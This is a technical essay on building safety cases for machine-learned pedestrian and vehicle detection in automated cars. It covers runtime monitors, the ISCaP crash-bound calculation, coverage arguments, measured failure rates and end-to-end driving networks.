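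The fallback ensures that the car treats a half-hidden person as a pedestrian, but it also makes the car treat a litter bin as one. The number of such false alarms depends on how often the network is unsure. With 20 objects in view and 5 per cent of them in the uncertain range, the car would treat one object per frame as a pedestrian by default, and on most streets nearly all of these would be shorter than 2.44 metres. Salay and Czarnecki accept that applying the rule to all objects would be unrealistic and that it is worthwhile only for the doubtful ones.

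The fallback fails for the person in the dark coat because the network is wrong but confident, so the rule is never applied. The fallback can only be as reliable as the network's confidence estimate, which tends to be least reliable for unusual inputs, where it is needed most.

### People the detector never reported

All of these arrangements act on an object that some part of the software has already found. An empty list from the detector breaks no rule about height, shape or labels, so a monitor that receives only this list can't distinguish an empty street from one where the detector missed a child.

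The monitor needs information from another source to notice the miss. An earlier frame helps only if the detector found the child in it. Lidar can detect a solid object where the camera's list has none, but it also has weaknesses, for example with dark clothing that reflects little light, so both sensors can miss the same person. A map can reveal a missed traffic light, because the light's location is fixed, but not a missed pedestrian.

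Salay and Czarnecki's "safety envelope" builds on such a second source. A conventionally programmed obstacle detector runs beside the network and is solely responsible for avoiding collisions, while the network only improves the car's behaviour within the limits the detector sets. Of their arrangements, this one depends least on the network, and it works to the extent that engineers can specify "obstacle".

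Safety rules applied after perception still depend on what perception detects. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that turns rules about the scene into limits on acceleration and steering, then replaces the proposed command with the nearest one within those limits. Suppose the driving software proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², but the rule for a pedestrian ahead limits acceleration to at most −4 m/s². The guard makes the car brake at 4 m/s². If the description of the scene doesn't include the pedestrian, no limit applies and the car accelerates.

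In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), software checks driving decisions against rules from the British Highway Code. A vision-language model extracts the facts needed for the check from the camera image. The logic is exact, but the check treats any fact the model gets wrong as true.

Salay and Czarnecki also propose collecting the inputs on which a detector has low confidence and using them to improve the next data set. Inputs that trigger monitor alarms can be added to the same collection. If the detector confidently misses a person and no other source reports them, there is no alarm and the input is not collected.

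## Can the parts together stand in for a complete specification in a safety case?

When a detector confidently misses a person, a monitor may find no sign of the error, so a carmaker needs other reasons to believe that such misses are rare enough. It presents those reasons in a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its stated use. If perception had a complete specification, much of the argument would consist of checking the software against it. Partial specifications and data requirements can support a large part of the same argument, but they give little support to claims about inputs that nobody anticipated.

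*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes the safety case from the argument inside it. The argument connects claims to evidence, while the safety case also includes the documents it refers to, such as test reports. Good test reports alone are therefore not a safety case, because someone still has to show how they support the claim that the risk is acceptable. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches.

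### Three jobs of a complete specification

In such an argument, a complete specification would do the three jobs in this table. Partial specifications take over some of each.

| Job | What takes over | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trace behaviour to hazards | Conditions on the output, data set requirements and the input risk profile, each linked to a hazard | How the training data produced the behaviour |
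| Decide whether any output is right | Labels for collected images; concept rules, invariances and consistency rules for the rest | Outputs that have no label and break no rule |
| Support claims about unseen inputs | Invariances near known inputs; coverage and sampling elsewhere | Conditions missing from the list, and differences within a class |

Engineers can trace requirements as far as the training data, but not into the trained network. Salay and colleagues point out that a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is abstract but can be complete and traceable to a hazard. Engineers can also specify the data in detail and verify the collected data against that specification. Gauerhof's *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* proposes explicit links between the documents, data and test results of each development stage, to make up for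 the missing connection between requirements and lines of code. With such links, an engineer can repeat the right tests when a requirement changes, but still cannot find the part of the network that makes it miss wheelchair users.

Outputs are hardest to judge on the road, where there are no labels and a post misclassified as a pedestrian can pass both the height rule and the consistency rule.

### From a crash rate to a missed detection

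*The missing link* uses two sample claims from an earlier safety case template to illustrate the gap between a vehicle's safety targets, which concern crashes, and its detector's test results, which concern images. One claim is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images containing them. The template doesn't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

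The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), the template that *The missing link* proposes, makes this connection with arithmetic. Every step from a larger claim to smaller ones is a deduction, so generalising from samples happens only at the ends of the branches. The top claim limits the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by a perception error. In simplified notation, the limit is

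crash bound = R + Σ E(h) × M(h) × C(h)

where the sum runs over the listed hazards h. E(h) is the exposure, meaning how often the hazardous situation arises. M(h) is the chance that perception then makes a series of errors that could cause a crash, and C(h) is the chance that a crash follows. R covers hazards that are not on the list. Because miss rates depend on conditions such as weather or crowding, the team splits M further:

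M(h) = Σ q(k) × M(h, k)

where q(k) is the share of these situations that occur in condition k.

The different kinds of partial specification enter at different points:

- **Assumptions** limit the whole argument to the ODD. The argument also assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed, so a team that expects the camera to fail sometimes must include that rate.
- **Conditions on the output** determine which errors count. For a stopped car ahead, only a failure to detect that car matters, however many distant cars the detector misses.
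- **Coverage** determines the conditions k, which a team can take from a checklist such as CV-HAZOP. Each condition needs its own test set.
- **Risk** enters through E and C, which determine how low the miss rate must be.

A team can work down from a tolerable crash rate to a limit for each condition, or up from test results to an estimate of the crash rate. Developers retrain the detector often, but each time only its measured error rates and the totals that depend on them change. The test sets and the structure of the argument stay the same.

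### A stopped car ahead

*The missing link* works through the hazard that Salvi and colleagues also used, a stopped car ahead, but with PointPillars, a detector for lidar data, on the KITTI street scenes. The top speed of 40 km/h and the rate of ten frames a second are the same. The car drives in a small city, by day and in clear summer weather. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The car approaches a stopped car and interrupts its braking. In the worst case, an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, causes a crash.
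2. The tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 5 + 9 = 14 frames.
3. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones, which contained more than ten objects within 40 metres. To allow for sampling error, the calculation uses upper limits of 6.7 and 11.0 per cent.
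4. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones.
5. Ordinary scenes make up at most 97.3 per cent of the total and crowded ones at most 4.3 per cent. M is therefore 0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.
6. With one stopped car every 500 metres, E is 0.0022 per frame. The calculation sets C to 1, as if every such series of misses caused a crash. The bound is then 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, plus R.

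At ten frames a second, this bound allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving. An actual crash rate that high would be intolerable, but the bound is a cautious upper limit that assumes a stopped car at every junction. The example gives no target rate to compare it with and leaves R unspecified.

*The missing link* observes that crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of M, although their measured miss rate was slightly lower than that of ordinary scenes. Their share is large because the test set of crowded scenes is small. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the bound would fall to about a ninth of its current value without any change to the detector.

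The small sample also makes the published bound too optimistic. A miss rate of 4.5 per cent in 67 frames means three misses, which is too few for the approximation behind the 11 per cent limit. An exact calculation gives a limit of 15.4 per cent, which raises the crash bound about sixteenfold. A team can see from the ISCaP calculation, but not from the detector's average score, that it needs more test frames of crowded scenes.

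Independence is the weakest assumption. *The missing link* acknowledges that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every frame. Suppose 1 in 1,000 stopped cars has a shape that the detector never recognises. M is then at least 10⁻³, ten times the calculated value, however well the detector performs on other cars. The team can give unusual cars their own condition k and formula only if it has thought of them.

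### Is every dangerous input known, or close to a known one?

For R, *The missing link* suggests using a list of pre-crash situations from the United States that accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The other 0.6 per cent would be the basis for the bound on unlisted hazards. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

The list also describes traffic situations but not the conditions that make perception fail. Gauerhof begins with a fatal accident in which Tesla's Autopilot misclassified a crossing lorry with a white tarpaulin. A list of traffic situations would obviously include a crossing vehicle but might not include the tarpaulin. In ISCaP, any unlisted condition falls into the "nominal" category together with ordinary scenes. *The missing link* proposes splitting this category in future versions.

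Salay and Czarnecki address this problem with a "coverage argument". They call an input missing from the data a known unknown if it is similar enough to a known example for software to derive its label. One example is a labelled street scene with snow added. They call any other missing input an unknown unknown. They argue that safety-relevant inputs are very likely to be known or known unknowns. If that is true, they conclude, errors on unknown unknowns can be assumed not to affect safety.

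The conclusion needs a number to be useful. If u is the share of safety-relevant inputs that are unknown unknowns, and p is the miss rate on all others, then

total miss rate ≤ (1 − u) × p + u

because in the worst case the detector misses every unknown unknown. If p is 0.1 per cent and the team can tolerate 0.2 per cent in total, u must be at most about 0.1 per cent. The worst case is pessimistic. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign with the same meaning, the car still stops. The argument also needs separate evidence for p, since deriving the right label for a snowy image doesn't mean that the detector outputs it.

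Statisticians can estimate u from the encounters a test fleet has already recorded. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a fleet records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and 40 kinds of encounter occur only once, an estimated 0.4 per cent of future encounters will be of a new kind, four times the limit above. The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts the encounters, and it holds only for the same roads and period. A new kind may also closely resemble an old one, in which case it is a known unknown.

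Field data matter more here than any count within an existing data set. Czarnecki and Salay describe seven factors that make perception uncertain, most of which affect whether a team can trust its measured miss rate.

| Factor | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Is someone pushing a bicycle a pedestrian? | Expert review; disagreement between labellers |
| Coverage of development data | Nobody on crutches in the images | Coverage counts; extensive field testing |
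| Situation | A distant person half hidden by a van | Miss rates by distance, occlusion and light |
| Sensor | Too few pixels at 40 metres | Tests with different sensor properties |
| Labels | A labeller overlooks a child | Comparison of several labellers |
| Model | The network is unsure about a seated person | Confidence estimates |
| Operational domain | A knock has shifted the camera | Frequency of inputs unlike the training data |

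Coverage and the operational domain bear most directly on u. Czarnecki and Salay suggest using an autoencoder to find unfamiliar inputs. Because it has learned only from the training images, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. A team that drives in several new cities and finds almost no unfamiliar images has some evidence for the coverage argument.

A low count can also mean that the novelty detector misses new things. The team can test this by leaving all images of wheelchair users out of the autoencoder's training data and measuring what share of them the detector flags. If it flags 60 per cent, and on the road it correctly flags 1 image in 10,000 as new, the true frequency of new images is about 1 in 6,000. But the team chose wheelchair users for the test, and novelties it did not foresee may be harder to detect.

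Detecting that an input is unfamiliar doesn't identify it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a network trained on Cityscapes that is given an image of a dog crossing the road. The data set has no class for dogs, so every class the network can assign is wrong. A monitor may reject the output, but the car must then respond safely without a correct classification, for instance by slowing down.

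Abrecht and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine all the relevant properties of the open road, so they ask for an argument that the unknown ones add little risk. They recommend recording data in varied real conditions instead of on a test track, so that unspecified details vary by chance. The argument also has to be renewed, because seasons, ageing sensors and new kinds of vehicle change the inputs. ISO 21448 requires validation that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and monitoring after release.

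The measured miss rate, the novelty count and tests of known weaknesses support each other because each has a different gap. A miss rate applies only to the population that the test images represent. Tests with blur or rain help show whether it holds slightly beyond that population, and monitors can limit the harm where it doesn't. Together, this evidence can make a large u increasingly unlikely, but it doesn't prove that u is small.

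### Should measured failure rates carry the argument?

If no one can specify pedestrian detection, a carmaker could try to measure how often the car fails instead. In the crudest version of this, which Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap", a company builds the vehicle first and then tries to prove its safety only by driving it, which requires a large fleet and many years.

Their framework, which BMW used for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, measures the parts separately. In a simplified example, the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After an allowance for the limited sample, their miss probabilities are p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake with probability

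p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about once in 91,000 encounters. A test of the whole car would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

Most of this reduction comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Even if no two sensors missed the same person in the 1,000 encounters, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such joint failures are rarer than about 1 in 330. A camera, a lidar and a radar work differently, so they should often fail on different people, but dark clothing can affect both the camera and the lidar. The framework therefore includes a separate analysis of dependent failures.

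The carmaker compares the result with a limit on harm. Werling and colleagues use a "positive risk balance", under which the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers, with a safety margin. In their invented figures, a billion hours of manual driving lead to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For brief situations, such as a person stepping into the lane, the risk is

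injuries per hour = λ × b × c × i

where λ is how often the situation occurs per hour, b is the probability that the car then behaves hazardously, c is the probability that this causes a collision and i is the probability that the collision causes an injury. Suppose the team allots a tenth of the human rate to people stepping into the lane, and this happens once in 10,000 hours. If half of the failures to brake cause a collision, and 30 per cent of collisions cause a severe injury, the car may fail to brake in at most 1 in 1,000 cases.

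Engineers using the framework still write behavioural requirements, for example that the system must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. Werling and colleagues accept that any perception system will sometimes violate this, and they criticise ISO 26262 for expecting developers to resolve every error they find. They measure the violations instead, then simulate the whole vehicle to check that the total risk stays below the limit. A sensitivity analysis shows whether a high estimate comes from poor performance or too little data. The same question arises for the crowded scenes in the ISCaP example.

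The framework gives measured rates a larger role than Salay and Czarnecki do, but it needs partial specifications to define what to measure. It also depends on a narrow ODD. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can be claimed to find every hazard, even for a traffic jam system, and a city street has many more hazards.

### What an average can hide

Measured error rates can mislead when the team counts errors without asking which ones matter. Abrecht and colleagues warn that average scores can hide weaknesses, especially if the test set consists mostly of ordinary cases. Two networks with the same score can fail in very different ways.

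The stopped-car example shows how large the effect can be. Detector A misses 5 per cent of frames at random. Detector B misses only 1 per cent, but these are all the frames showing one kind of car, which makes up 1 per cent of stopped cars. B has the lower average miss rate, but under the ISCaP assumptions it misses a car in at least 14 of 55 frames once in 100 approaches, while A does so about once in 2.6 million.

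A requirement that limits missed frames per approach would reveal the difference if the test data include the cars that B cannot detect. Gauerhof likewise argues that the best method on a benchmark may not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe because it meets its safety requirements. A limit on missed frames is still a partial specification, since it doesn't define what counts as a car, but it focuses measurement on errors that could cause a crash.

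### A hazard in a component with no safety rating

A safety argument can also leave out a component because of its rating. ISO 26262 has a rating below its integrity levels A to D called QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that learned perception components with this rating can still cause accidents.

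The worked example is hands-off driving, in which the car steers on motorways while the driver supervises. A perception component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In the example, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, but the component wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The system then calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

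Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard 2 out of 3 for severity, 2 out of 4 for exposure and 2 out of 3 for controllability class. Under ISO 26262, these values lead to QM, which requires no special measures. But they read ISO 21448 as requiring the team to assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation is.

The researchers did this hazard analysis on paper, without measuring any perception errors. They assumed that the remaining risk was too high so that they could show what would follow. The case shows that a rating can miss a hazard, but not how often this happens.

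They then derive detailed requirements, some of which are mismatched. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it would make 180,000 in ten hours, so the first requirement would allow 1,800 errors and the second only one.

This example matters for partial specifications because the component checks an assumption, and its errors also undermine the evidence for every function designed only for motorways. A safety case so needs an error rate for each component that checks the ODD, whatever its rating under ISO 26262.

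### What survives when one network drives?

ISCaP can be used only if perception produces an output that can be inspected. An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, such as a steering angle, without a separate list of pedestrians and cars. In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this design. The standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components that people can understand and analyse one by one. Engineers may find parts with distinct functions inside a trained network, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. In some cases, an end-to-end network also needs exponentially more training data than a design with programmed parts.

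Some partial specifications still apply to such a network, though often in a different form:

| Kind | With an end-to-end network |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Still apply, but something else must check them |
| Conditions on the output | Apply to the car's movement, such as its distance from people |
| Rules about the concept | Have no "pedestrian" output to apply to |
| Invariances | Apply to steering and braking, with a tolerance |
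| Coverage | Still applies, but must include how traffic reacts to the car |
| Ranking by harm | Ranks whole driving situations |

In the ISCaP example, the team can still calculate how often the car approaches a stopped vehicle, but it has to count dangerous interruptions in braking because it can no longer count missed detections. To show with 95 per cent confidence that these interruptions occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches, it needs about 30,000 independent approaches without one. The lidar detector's test supported a bound of that size with 1,546 labelled frames, but only by assuming that misses were independent. The approval trap is therefore harder to avoid when a team cannot measure the parts separately.

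System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for control actions that could be unsafe, such as braking too late. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends it from operation to the whole life of an end-to-end driving system, including data preparation, training and verification, and uses the results to design safety monitoring and responses. This can identify where a hazard might originate, but it doesn't supply the error rates that ISCaP would take from perception tests.

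*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) is about reusable argument structures for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which connect images and language to driving actions, and uses a model called SimLingo as its example. If a model can also describe the scene in words or draw boxes around people, engineers can test those descriptions and boxes as they would test the output of a separate perception system. But a low miss rate for the boxes is not evidence that the car will brake, because a network can identify a pedestrian correctly in its output and still plan a path that doesn't account for that person.

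A safety envelope like Salay and Czarnecki's, in which a separate obstacle detector limits what the network may do, restores more of the argument. Engineers can apply ISCaP to that detector, with its own test sets and miss rates, and the end-to-end network can change without affecting those results. The argument then covers collisions with objects the detector can report, but not paths that are dangerous for other reasons, such as a turn into the wrong lane on an empty road.
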